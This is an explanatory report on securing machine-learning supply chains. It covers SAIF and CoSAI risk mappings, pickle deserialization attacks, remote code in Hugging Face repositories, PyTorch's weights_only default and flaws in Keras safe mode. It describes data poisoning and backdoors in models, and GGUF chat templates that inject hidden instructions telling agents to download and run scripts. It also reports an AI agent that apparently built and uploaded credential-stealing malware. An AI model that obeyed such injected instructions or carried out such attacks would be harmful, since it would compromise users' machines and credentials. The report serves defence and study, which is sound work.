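# Secure-by-default machine-learning tools and access controls on model and data inventories

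## What needs protecting in a machine-learning system, and from what?

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. To build a fraud detector, for instance, an engineer gives a training program several million past card payments, each labelled "honest" or "fraudulent", and the program adjusts a large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until its guesses agree well enough with the labels. Anyone who copies the weights and the design that specifies how to apply them to a new payment has the model. Changing the weights changes what the model does.

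Organisations that use machine learning accumulate model files, training data and specialised software for handling both. Security guidance repeatedly recommends three protections for these assets. Secure-by-default tools are safe as shipped, so a user must deliberately change them to make them less safe. An inventory is a full record of the organisation's models, datasets, code and transformation tools (the programs that clean or convert data). Access controls limit who can read, change or release each item. How much each protection helps depends on what an attacker wants and at what stage of a model's life the attacker gains access.

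### From raw data to a running server

A hypothetical payments firm with a fraud model of this kind employs 30 data scientists, who build models, and 4 platform engineers, who maintain the machines. Each model passes through six automated jobs: ingest, train, evaluate, register, deploy and serve. The firm rents its computing from a cloud provider, and all 34 people and all 6 jobs share one cloud role, a named set of permissions that the provider checks whenever a person or job tries to read a file or start a machine. Sharing one role is convenient because nothing fails for lack of a permission.

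The fraud model starts as raw data. The ingest job copies payment records and customers' dispute reports into cloud storage, perhaps with a list of suspicious merchants that the firm bought from a broker. Cleaning programs remove duplicates, deal with missing values and put everything into one format. The result is a dataset, the first artifact (any stored product of machine-learning work) in the chain. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that writes security guidance, wants a manifest to accompany it. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) lists what the manifest should include, which is the exact version and origin of each source, what the cleaning programs did to the data, some statistics on the dataset's contents, and a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes.

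Next, the training job runs inside a container (a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run), which software such as Kubernetes starts and stops. The job uses a framework, a library of ready-made training code such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. It reads the dataset, the firm's training code, a settings file and often a model from another organisation that serves as a starting point. At intervals it saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and the last good checkpoint becomes the candidate model file. In some model file formats, a file can run code as soon as a program opens it.

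Even small settings need protecting. Developers of large language models, the kind behind chatbots, set how much of the training data comes from each source. CoSAI gives the example of 80 per cent from high-confidence sources, 15 per cent from trusted news and 5 per cent from forums. Someone who secretly changes these proportions can slant the model without altering any document, so CoSAI wants a cryptographic record of them.

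The evaluate job then loads the candidate, runs it on payments that were not in its training data, and writes a report of its scores. This step has its own code and test data, and an attacker who controls either can make a bad model pass without altering the model.

If the scores are good enough, the register job enters the model in a model registry, which is software that stores or points to model versions with their metadata and approval status. Google Cloud's Vertex AI Model Registry, for example, tracks versions, evaluation scores and deployment status, according to Curry and Beanish's *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*. At the payments firm, a data scientist looks at the entry and marks it approved.

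The deploy job takes the approved version and builds a container image, a stored template from which the cloud can start identical containers. The image holds the model file, the serving software and a configuration file. The serve job runs last, and its server deserializes the model file, which means turning it back into live objects in memory. Each time a customer pays, the checkout system sends the payment details over the network and the server returns a fraud score.

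A large language model goes through more stages. CoSAI describes at least three: initial training on huge quantities of text, fine-tuning for particular tasks, and deployment into applications. Different teams usually handle each stage, with separate storage in between. The application may add input and output filters, and a database of company documents that it searches for background on each question. All of these add software that someone could attack.

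Storage is involved in nearly every step, and CoSAI calls it a common route for insiders. Anyone who can write to the data store can make subtle changes to the training data. If permissions are badly set or cryptographic signing is inadequate, a malicious insider could alter stored weights and compromise many downstream applications unnoticed. CoSAI adds that changes to a few weights may have little visible effect until, at some threshold, the model's behaviour shifts dramatically.

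### Confidentiality, integrity, authentication, authorisation

Four terms from computer security describe what the firm wants for all this. Confidentiality means that only those with permission can read something, such as a payment record or a model file. Integrity means that only those with permission can change it, and that any other change is detected. Authentication means establishing which person or program is making a request. Authorisation means deciding whether that person or program may do what it asks.

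The shared role breaks the last of these. The cloud provider may authenticate every request correctly, but it then authorises all forty identities to do the same things, because they all hold the same permissions. The serve job needs to read one model file, but it can also overwrite the training data. Since it answers requests from a network, it is probably the easiest of the six jobs for an outsider to reach. If a data scientist types a password into a fake login page, the attacker gains the ability to release models as well as experiment on them. The usual remedy is role-based access control, which grants permissions to roles designed for particular tasks and then assigns people and programs to those roles.

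### Four risks in Google's framework

Google's widely known Secure AI Framework (SAIF) divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, and lists 15 risks, as Curry and Beanish describe. Some, such as tricking a chatbot with a cleverly worded prompt, have little to do with stored files. SAIF's infrastructure controls address four of the risks, and Google's *Risks*, the framework's catalogue of threats, defines each of the four.

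Data poisoning means altering the data used in training or retraining by deleting records, changing them or adding false ones. The attacker may want to make the model worse, bias it towards a particular answer, or plant a backdoor, so that it works normally until a chosen condition triggers different behaviour. In the payments firm, somebody could relabel one criminal group's past frauds as honest purchases. Attackers can alter data before it reaches the organisation, in storage or during training. Google cites researchers who showed that they could pollute popular public data sources at minimal cost.

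Model source tampering covers changes to a model's source code, its weights or its dependencies, which are the outside packages that the code relies on. Those packages rely on others, so a model can be exposed through code many layers removed from its own. Google gives the example of an attack on the nightly build of PyTorch, the version that its developers compile each day. The attacker used dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches a hostile package instead of the intended one of the same name. The hostile package then ran a malicious program on users' machines. An attacker can also put a backdoor in the definition of the network's architecture. Such a backdoor can survive a full retraining because retraining replaces only the weights.

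Model exfiltration, SAIF's term for model theft, means copying a model without permission. Google says a generative model saved as a file is small enough for a thief to move without much difficulty. The thief may be an insider, an outsider who breaks into a cloud account, or an outsider who takes over an insider's account. The catalogue's real example is Meta's Llama, a language model that leaked online, bypassing the licence review Meta had meant to use to control access. SAIF treats reverse engineering as a separate risk, in which an attacker builds an imitation from the model's answers without touching the file. The framework's remedy is to control who can use the application.

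Model deployment tampering is unauthorised change to the components that put a model into production and keep it running. An attacker can alter the deployment process so that the model behaves differently after release than it did in testing, or attack the software that serves the model. Google mentions critical flaws in TorchServe, a widely used server for PyTorch models, that let attackers run code remotely. It also cites researchers who found that models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, ran on common infrastructure where one malicious model could tamper with any other.

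The distinction between source tampering and deployment tampering is less clear than the separate names suggest. Google stops to explain that the nightly-build attack hit code that PyTorch depends on, while the TorchServe flaws were in the software that serves finished models. The distinction is also hard to draw at the payments firm. Swapping the model's weights in storage is source tampering. Making the same swap while the deploy job is building its image looks more like deployment tampering, though customers whose payments the model misjudges will not notice a difference.

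### Which control goes with which risk

Google's *Controls* defines SAIF's four infrastructure controls. Inventory management means tracking all data, code, models and transformation tools. Access control means minimising internal access to models, weights and datasets. Integrity management means being able to verify that nobody has altered the data, models or code behind a model. Secure-by-default tooling means choosing frameworks, libraries, systems and hardware that protect AI assets by default. The table shows which risks Google maps to each control.

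| Control | Data poisoning | Model source tampering | Model exfiltration | Model deployment tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and data inventory management | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model and data access controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model and data integrity management | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Secure-by-default ML tooling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tooling control is the only one that Google links to all four risks, and the only one in the table that it links to deployment tampering. A "No" in the table means that Google drew no link between the control and the risk, which is weak evidence that the control would do nothing. Google defines access control to include models "in production use", and integrity management to include deployment. Taking release permissions away from the payments firm's 30 data scientists would surely make it harder for any of them to tamper with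 the server. The table also leaves out measures that Google applies to every risk, such as threat detection and incident response.

The cloud provider and the customer divide the work. For each control, Curry and Beanish separate what Google Cloud does by default from what a customer should consider setting up. For access control, Google Cloud encrypts data in storage and in transit, while the customer writes the rules about which identity may do what. Encryption does not solve the payments firm's problem, because the storage service decrypts a file for any identity with permission to read it, and all forty of the firm's identities have that permission.

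On 16 September 2025, the standards consortium OASIS Open, which hosts CoSAI, announced that Google had donated SAIF's data to the coalition. The donation included a risk map, now called the CoSAI Risk Map (OASIS Open, *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI*, 2025). Srinivasan and Rao (2026), who help lead the coalition's technical work, count more than 45 partner organisations, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic.

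CoSAI has since expanded the map in its public repository, secure-ai-tooling. It now lists malicious model loaders, where the attack happens as a program deserialises a model file, as a separate risk. Google's 15 risks had no separate entry for this. CoSAI has also changed some of the links between risks and controls. Integrity management now counts as a protection against exfiltration, and a newer control, which includes checking a model's hash or signature when it is used, addresses deployment tampering. Two of the "No" entries above therefore look more like early judgements than settled findings.

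The coalition has also recorded how much access an attacker needs for each risk. According to a design note for the map (CoSAI, 2025), people with elevated privileges and whoever runs the underlying infrastructure can carry out deployment tampering. That group is small in most organisations, but in the payments firm it includes every data scientist and every job, because their shared role gives them all elevated privileges.

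A map of this kind shows which control should help against which risk, but not how much. The same design note describes its cross-references to other security frameworks as a "best-effort" exercise and mentions confidence scores only as a possible later addition. Two controls in one column count the same even if one stops nearly every attack and the other stops hardly any. Data poisoning is the clearest example of the problem. It has a "Yes" in all four rows, so a firm that counted entries would think itself well covered, but an attacker can alter a public data source before the firm downloads it without needing any of the firm's permissions.

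## Why can opening a model file run someone else's code?

Before the payments firm's server can score a payment, it has to deserialize the fraud model. Some file formats hold the values themselves, and the loading program copies them into place. Pickle, the format that comes with the Python programming language, holds instructions for rebuilding the objects, and the loading program carries out the instructions that the file's creator chose. The *pickle* module's documentation opens with a warning that the module is not secure and that people should load only data they trust.

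### A pickle file is a small program

Pickle became popular because it can save almost any Python object with little effort, and PyTorch uses it to save models. Python reads a pickle with a stack machine, which works on a stack, a pile of items that it adds to and takes from only at the top. The machine runs the pickle's instructions in order, without branching, and returns the item on top of the stack when it reaches the stop instruction (Applegate and Kellas, *PICKLEFUZZER*, 2026). About half of the available instructions only push new data, such as a number or text, onto the stack.

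The danger comes mainly from two other kinds of instruction. An import instruction names a function, which the machine finds among the Python code installed on the computer and pushes onto the stack. A call instruction, the best known of which is REDUCE, takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and pushes the result.

Pickle needs these instructions because copying values is sometimes not enough to rebuild an object. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tensor (a grid of numbers) whose values are stored in a separate file. To rebuild it, the loading program has to call a function that reads that file. The programmer arranges this by giving the object a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with. Python runs the method when it saves the object, and writes the function's name and the arguments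 into the pickle. On loading, the machine imports the function and calls it. Pickle doesn't require the function to be related to tensors.

Suppose someone defines an object whose `__reduce__` method returns Python's `print` function and the word "hello". Apart from some bookkeeping, the saved file contains five instructions.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
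| Import `print` | Finds Python's built-in `print` function | `print` |
| Push "hello" | Adds the text | `print`, "hello" |
| Make an argument list | Wraps the text so that a function can receive it | `print`, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | Calls `print` with the text, and "hello" appears on the screen | `None` |
| STOP | Returns the top item to the program that asked for the file | empty |

The word appears before the loading program has received anything. The program then receives `None`, Python's value for "nothing", because `print` returns no result. A program that expected a model would probably stop with an error at this point, but the function has already run. The loading computer does not need the original object's definition, since the file contains only the name `print` and the text. It does not need any code from the attacker either, because every Python installation includes functions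 that pass commands to the operating system, and a file can name one of those as easily as it names `print`. The result is arbitrary code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on the victim's machine with the victim's permissions. Pickle's lack of branches does not prevent this, because the function it calls can contain them.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a third kind of risky instruction, which alters an existing object. Most uses are harmless, such as adding an item to a list. But a file can also alter objects outside the model, including some of Python's internal tables, and so change what the file's later instructions do.

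If a data scientist at the payments firm opens a malicious pickle file to try out a downloaded model, the attacker's commands run with the permissions of the firm's shared role. Those commands could copy the customer records or replace the fraud model in production.

A pickle inside a model file is not always obvious, because PyTorch and other frameworks pack pickles inside ZIP files and other archives. Qin and colleagues therefore count a model as pickle-based if the loader has to interpret at least one pickle, whatever the file's extension.

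### Formats that store code and formats that store data

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) classifies formats by how they represent the model and how much of it they store. A code-based format such as pickle stores the program's objects directly, while a data-based format stores a description of them, for instance in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. A self-contained file has everything a program needs to rebuild the model in one step, but a weights-only file has just the numbers, so the user must get the model's design from somewhere else.

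The table places six common formats on these axes. Digregorio and colleagues classify the first four. Qin and colleagues classify safetensors and GGUF as data-based. GGUF is a format for running language models on one's own computer.

| Format | Code or data | How much the file holds | Can loading run the author's code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Code | Whole model or weights only | Yes, unless a restricted loader blocks it |
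| Keras archive | Data, with code added if the model has a Lambda layer | Whole model | Yes with safe mode off, and sometimes with it on |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Data | Whole model | Yes, by design |
| ONNX | Data | Whole model | Unlikely |
| safetensors | Data | Weights only | No |
| GGUF | Data | Weights, settings and often a chat template; the program that runs it supplies the rest | Only through a flaw in the program that loads it |

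A Lambda layer in a Keras model wraps Python code written by the model's author, so loading the layer might run that code. The risk is less obvious with SavedModel, because the file describes a graph of mathematical operations. However, some TensorFlow operations work with files and the network, and TensorFlow's developers describe the format as insecure for models from untrusted sources.

A description of a model can also cause code to run, as Keras archives show. The archive's JSON file lists each layer and names the Python class to build it from. Before version 3.9, Keras checked these names so loosely that a file could name an unrelated Python function, and Keras would import and call it, the same two steps that pickle's pair of instructions carries out. Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws leading to arbitrary code execution in Keras and in Skops, a format for another Python library.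 When they reported one of the Keras flaws, Google's security team replied that "models are code".

They conclude that the range of things a format can express matters more than whether it looks like data. This seems right, and it explains why ONNX does better than SavedModel in the table although both store graphs. An ONNX file can normally use only a limited set of predefined operations. In 2025 Kellas and colleagues reported that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used pickle, and they knew of no real attacks that used SavedModel or ONNX.

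A weights-only file avoids most of this risk by leaving out the model's design. The user then needs separate code for the design, and running that code carries the same risk if it comes from the same stranger as the weights.

### Python files stored next to the weights

On Hugging Face, each model has a repository, a folder of files that anyone can download if the owner makes it public. People usually load these models with transformers, a Python library that contains code for well-known designs. If a new design needs code that the library lacks, the model's author can put Python files in the repository and specify in a settings file which of them the library should use.

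*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes how loading a model can run code written by the model's author. If the user has turned on an option called `trust_remote_code`, the library downloads the model author's Python files and runs them with the user's full permissions while it loads the model. The language model DeepSeek-R1 came with a harmless file of this kind. Storing the weights in safetensors format doesn't prevent this, because the code is in a separate file.

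Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of the 2,107,935 repositories they examined on Hugging Face, or 1.74 per cent. They counted a repository if it had the platform's custom-code tag or contained Python files with certain names, so some of these models may load without the extra code. The number of such repositories created each month rose from fewer than a hundred in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. All 42 repositories on two smaller platforms, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, relied on custom code.

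Leaving the option off does not always protect the user. In July 2026, Mascellino reported in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that diffusers, another Hugging Face library, had three flaws. The flaws let a malicious repository bypass the safeguard against custom code and run its code on any machine that loaded it.

### Chat templates in GGUF files

A language model reads a single stretch of text, so before each reply a chat program has to join the whole conversation together, with marks to show who said what. It does this with a chat template, a small program written in a language called Jinja. A GGUF file usually includes the template among its settings. Models in other formats have theirs in a separate file.

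A malicious template could break out of Jinja and run Python code on the computer. The security firm JFrog knows of only one public case of this with GGUF files. Versions of llama-cpp-python before 0.2.72 ran templates with too few restrictions, so loading a malicious file could run an attacker's code. Later versions do not have this flaw, and neither do other GGUF programs such as Ollama. The same kind of mistake has also occurred outside GGUF. According to Elastic, another security company, attackers used a malicious dataset and a Jinja template to run code on Hugging Face's own servers in July 2026.

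The other danger does not depend on a flaw in the software. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can take a legitimate GGUF model, change only its template and share it again. When the user types a phrase the attacker chose, the template adds hidden instructions to the model's input. Otherwise the model behaves normally, and because its weights are unchanged, comparing them with the original's would not reveal the attack.

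This changes the model's behaviour but does not by itself run anything on the computer. Code can run if the model is an agent with permission to run commands, or if the user does what the model suggests. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes attackers trying both. An account called timdedid published models whose templates, when a trigger phrase appeared, instructed any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

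An account called Mir2k published two models that each had a Windows remote-control program hidden after the weights, where GGUF loaders do not read. The safetensors loader rejects files with surplus data like this. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, dates the uploads to 22 and 24 November. On 26 November Mir2k changed both models' templates so that every answer would begin with a command for the user to run, which would start the hidden program. Opening one of these files did not alone infect anybody.

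Pillar Security, where Fogel and Cohen work, reports that in January 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 180,000 quantized models, which store their weights less precisely to save space. About 88 per cent were in GGUF, and around 2,600 had distinct templates. That is few enough for people to read, and Pillar Security argues that anyone who reads a template can spot an added condition. But hardly anyone thinks of templates as code that needs a security check.

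### A credential stealer published by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, a new account published a malicious repository that looked like a version of Meta's Llama and combined author-supplied Python, pickle and a chat template. JFrog discovered it, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. The settings file pointed to Python files that stole credentials. Two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template contained code meant to break out of Jinja.

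The code collected passwords and keys from the machine's settings, along with any token for a Kubernetes service account (an identity used by a program), and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, built for offensive hacking and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had made, uploaded and tested the repository. Nobody has identified the person directing it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test triggered the code on the agent's own machine, which published its API key and database password.

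Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model with no weights in it. Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning about this one, which had no pickle to inspect. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

The defences against the three methods were uneven. PyTorch's default settings since version 2.6 would have blocked the pickles. Transformers runs templates in a restricted environment that would have stopped the Jinja attack, but some other servers run them without that restriction. A user who had turned on `trust_remote_code` had no comparable protection against the Python files.

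### How common are pickles and malicious models?

Kellas and colleagues measured the use of pickle in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, about 44.9 per cent of these 16,661 repositories contained a pickle model. Users downloaded the repositories containing pickle models about 2.1 billion times a month. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were of repositories that also offered a safetensors version, so it is unclear how often anybody opened the pickle. The other 400 million or so were of repositories that had only pickle.

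Qin and colleagues later examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, again with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, and found pickle in 929 of them, or 9.3 per cent. Kellas and colleagues' figure of 44.9 per cent, from a little over a year earlier, covers popular repositories of every age rather than only new ones, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure a fall in pickle use over that time. The most likely explanation is that most developers of new models have moved to other formats while many older models still use pickle.

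The two teams also identified pickles differently, but the difference is too small to explain the gap. Kellas and colleagues went by file names, while Qin and colleagues tested the files that Hugging Face had not scanned successfully and ruled out only 580 of 10,125 suspected pickles. Large publishers still use pickle. The most popular pickle-based model in the newer count came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

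Estimates of how many models are dangerous differ far more widely. Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, had examined 4.47 million model versions by April 2025. It had flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to figures cited by Digregorio and colleagues. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and confirmed five malicious models, all GGUF files.

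The numbers differ partly because they count different things. Protect AI counted issues, nearly seven per affected model, and its total accumulated over many versions of the same models. Düzgün's tool looks for suspicious templates and hidden data in GGUF files, so it would not detect a malicious pickle. According to Faisal, the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, which makes the five roughly one in 45,000. Düzgün also counted only what was still online that day, which excluded the AI agent's 13 repositories because they had gone offline two days earlier.

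The larger part of the problem is probably that a scanner flags what a file might do, and someone then has to find out what it actually does. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a Keras model with a Lambda layer that did nothing, Protect AI's scanner labelled it suspicious and JFrog's labelled it unsafe. Kellas and colleagues describe a harmless model for finding names in English text, with over a million downloads, that set off a warning on Hugging Face. To confirm that it was harmless, they had to go through its operations by hand and then read the source code of the library that made it. In Qin and colleagues' sample, Hugging Face had marked 2,998 pickle files "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and the researchers counted all 21 as benign.

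A model file that runs hidden code may not be an attack. *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* describes an earlier JFrog search that found roughly 100 models performing hidden and unwanted actions. JFrog considered 10 of them malicious. Most of the others seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users.

So the number of attacks is far below 352,000 but above five. Digregorio and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers monitored Hugging Face for three months and found 91 malicious models. That figure is perhaps a better guide to the scale of the problem, though the study covered only known deserialization weaknesses.

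The number of victims is harder still to estimate. Düzgün's five models had 2,428 downloads in total, which the report's title describes as "2400+ Victims", although its text says that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Also, anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program but not the template that would have prompted them to start it. Hugging Face has since disabled the five models, but Faisal found a copy of one still available on Ollama.

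Download counts can also be fake. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a repository that imitated an OpenAI model and included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. The repository showed more than 200,000 downloads in a day, but somebody had most likely inflated the number to make it look popular.

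## What changes when loading a model is secure by default?

PyTorch programs open saved models with a function called `torch.load`. For years, its default was ordinary pickle, which can run code chosen by the file's author. Version 1.13, in late 2022, added a safer option called `weights_only`, but programmers had to know about it and switch it on. Version 2.4 began to warn them that the default would change. In version 2.6, which Weekly Project News dates to 29 January 2025, PyTorch's developers switched the option on by default.

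PyTorch described the new default as an "important security improvement" and warned that it would break backward compatibility, so some programs written for older versions would stop working. Users can still choose the old behaviour.

*BC-Breaking Change*, the developer mikaylagawarecki's announcement of the change on PyTorch's forum, cited a recent attack at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. An intern there had attacked training on a large cluster, partly by putting code into model checkpoints. Training jobs reload their own checkpoints, for instance after a crash, so the intern did not have to trick anyone into downloading a stranger's model. An organisation also has little reason to suspect files that its own machines wrote.

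Any of the payments firm's 34 employees could do the same through their shared role. With `weights_only` on, the job should not run code from an altered checkpoint, though it would still load altered weights. The announcement says the intern also used other methods but does not describe them, so it is unclear how much of the attack the new default would have stopped.

### How the restricted loader works

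With `weights_only` on, PyTorch still reads a pickle but uses its own restricted unpickler (a program that reads pickles) instead of Python's. The restricted version follows the file's instructions in the same way until it reaches an import, when it looks for the function's name in an allowlist instead of importing it, and stops with an error if the name is missing.

The pickle that prints "hello" would fail at its first instruction, which imports `print`. The call comes three instructions later, so it would never run.

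According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the allowlist covers what a program needs to rebuild a state dict of plain tensors, along with some basic types. A state dict is a table that pairs the name of each group of weights with a tensor. It doesn't include the model's design, so the program builds an empty model from its own code and then fills in the weights from the table.

If a file names anything else, the error message offers two ways to continue. The user can turn `weights_only` off, which will probably work but lets the file run any code, or add the named function or class to the allowlist. The message says to do either only if the user trusts the source, but PyTorch can't check whether that trust is justified. Another function lists all the names in a file that are not yet on the allowlist. Because it examines the file without running it, it can miss types that the file assembles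 during loading.

Administrators can also set the option for a whole program without editing its code. One environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it starts) turns `weights_only` on even where the programmer turned it off. A second variable turns the option off, but only where the programmer left it unset. The payments firm's platform engineers could set the first variable in the container image for the serve job, without finding every call to `torch.load` in the data scientists' code.

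In September 2026, PyTorch (2026) announced that version 2.14 extends support for the same restriction from saved files to object collectives, the functions that machines in a training cluster use to send Python objects to each other. These objects are also sent as pickles, so without the restriction, one compromised machine could use them to attack the others.

NumPy, a widely used Python library for arrays of numbers, changed a similar default in 2019. Since version 1.16.3, its loading function has refused pickled data unless the programmer sets `allow_pickle` to true. This change was easier because NumPy stores ordinary numerical arrays as plain binary data and needs pickle only for arrays of other Python objects, so most files kept working. PyTorch's standard format has a pickle in every file, even if the file contains only weights. Blocking pickle altogether would have made them all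 unreadable, so PyTorch needed a loader that could accept some pickles and reject others.

### Harmless models that the loader rejects

Kellas and colleagues measured how often PyTorch's restricted loader would reject existing models. They took the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickles, traced which functions and classes each file used, and compared these with the loader's allowlist. The tracing worked for 1,426 repositories. In 219 of them (15.4 per cent), at least one model used a function or class that the loader does not allow by default.

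Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month, so the problem affects widely used models. But the files used only 36 different functions and classes outside the allowlist, many from well-known libraries such as NumPy and transformers. This suggests that a fairly small number of additions to the allowlist would let most of these models load. Someone would have to check each addition first, because an attacker could misuse a function that other models use harmlessly.

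Some libraries have avoided the problem by turning the protection off. Flair, a library for processing text, makes models that use functions outside the allowlist, so its developers changed its loading function to always set `weights_only` to false. Anyone who loads a Flair model in the usual way therefore loads it with ordinary pickle, without seeing PyTorch's error message or deciding whether to trust the model. Kellas and colleagues attribute such changes to convenience and pressure from users.

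PyTorch's environment variable would override Flair's choice, but the model would then fail to load until someone allowlisted the functions it needs. PyTorch's documentation recommends turning `weights_only` off for old checkpoints that contain a whole model instead of a state dict. That advice is reasonable for a firm's own old files if nobody has altered them.

A new default also doesn't protect people who keep using the old version. Digregorio and colleagues looked at Keras downloads after version 3.9 fixed a serious security flaw, and found that versions from 2023 still had many more downloads than most newer releases. This suggests that many users upgrade slowly, though the researchers do not treat it as rigorous proof, and automated systems may account for some of the downloads.

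The developers' prediction that the change would "incrementally improve" safety therefore seems about right. It protects people who load a downloaded file with a plain call to `torch.load` in a recent version of PyTorch, but not those who use Flair or who turn the option off after reading in an error message that this will probably work.

### Two flaws in PyTorch's restricted loader

Even a user who left `weights_only` on could be attacked through mistakes in the loader. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) describes the first of two such flaws, CVE-2025-32434 (a CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue), which let a malicious file run code. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, noted that people who understood the danger of ordinary loading would be relying on this option to protect them.

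The flaw affected versions up to 2.5.1. PyTorch fixed it in 2.6.0, the same release that changed the default. A team still on version 2.5 was therefore exposed even if it had turned on `weights_only` by hand. Teams on 2.6 already had the fix when the database published the flaw in April 2025, whether or not they knew about the option.

Upgrading to 2.6 did not protect users from the second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which Zhou also found. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the loader did not check some of a file's instructions, or whether the amount of data in the file matched the declared amount. A malicious file could therefore corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0, and the database published the advisory in January 2026.

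An allowlist of functions doesn't protect against that kind of mistake. The damage comes from how the loader handles memory, so the file doesn't need to name a forbidden function. Still, an attacker can exploit either flaw only if the victim has an outdated version of PyTorch, while ordinary pickle lets a malicious file run code in every version.

### Safe mode in Keras and Skops

Keras had a protective default before PyTorch did. Version 2.13, released in 2023, introduced `safe_mode`, which is on by default and blocks Lambda layers that contain stored Python code. Skops, which saves models made with the Python library scikit-learn, relies more on the user's judgment. It lists any types in a file that are not already marked as trusted, and loads the file only after the user approves them.

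When Digregorio and colleagues examined these protections, the public catalogue listed no flaws in safe mode or in Keras's current file format, and only one in Skops. They found their six flaws by manually reading the source code.

| Software and identifier | Mistake | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | Accepted unrelated Python functions as layers | Version 3.9 permits only a limited set of trusted modules |
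| Keras, CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | Let Lambda layers call Keras's internal functions, including one that turns safe mode off | Keras restricted which objects a file can use and put several internal functions on a denylist |
| Keras, CVE-2025-9905 | Ignored `safe_mode`, without a warning, for files in the older HDF5 format | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to these files too |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54413 | Did not check which parts of an approved object a file used, so the file could reach Python's internals | Version 0.12.0 checks the object's type and shows the user which parts the file will use |
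| Skops, CVE-2025-54412 | Checked one name, then used a different one to choose the function | Version 0.12.0 requires the two to agree |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54886 | Switched silently to a pickle-based loader when preparing a model's documentation page | Version 0.13.0 asks for explicit permission |

The second Keras flaw bypassed the fix for the first. Keras had limited files to a set of trusted modules, most of them its own. But an allowlist is unsafe if it permits even one dangerous function, and some functions in Keras's modules could do things that no model file should be able to do. One of them turned off the protection that was supposed to apply to the file.

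Two of the other mistakes came from support for older formats. Keras had a separate routine for loading HDF5 files and never passed the `safe_mode` setting to it. A programmer could write `safe_mode=True`, see no error and get no protection. Skops used an older loader when a file's contents were not in its own format, so a user could not tell from the file's name which loader would run. Digregorio and colleagues recommend that developers require users to turn on insecure older features explicitly.

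### Is safe mode a security boundary?

The HDF5 flaw also led to a disagreement about what safe mode is for. Digregorio and colleagues reported it to Google's open-source security team, which handles reports for Keras. The team marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said it would no longer treat `safe_mode` as a security boundary, a barrier users can rely on to keep attackers out. It conceded that `safe_mode` was "maybe a poor name". The flaw in Lambda layers had led the team to doubt that Python could ever load an untrusted model safely.

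Google's team added that it did not speak for the Keras developers, who might disagree. The researchers then reported the flaw directly to those developers, who fixed it. Google also assigned the flaw a CVE number.

The two positions can be reconciled. The Keras developers could close a particular hole, and Google's team could want it closed, without either promising that there were no others. Google's advice seems safer for users to follow, because researchers found three ways around safe mode in quick succession. But a user who reads only the Keras documentation sees an option called "safe" that is on by default, and would not learn from its name that Google's security team advises against relying on it.

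A survey by Digregorio and colleagues suggests that such options affect how comfortable people feel. Sixty-two people completed it, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 53 who had experience loading or sharing models, nine of whom gave cybersecurity as their main field. The researchers did not tell participants that the survey was about security. Participants looked at four short programs that load a shared model and rated how comfortable they would be with each, from 1 to 10.

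| Program | Average comfort | Participants worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode` off | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, `safe_mode` on | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | 7.0 | 13 |

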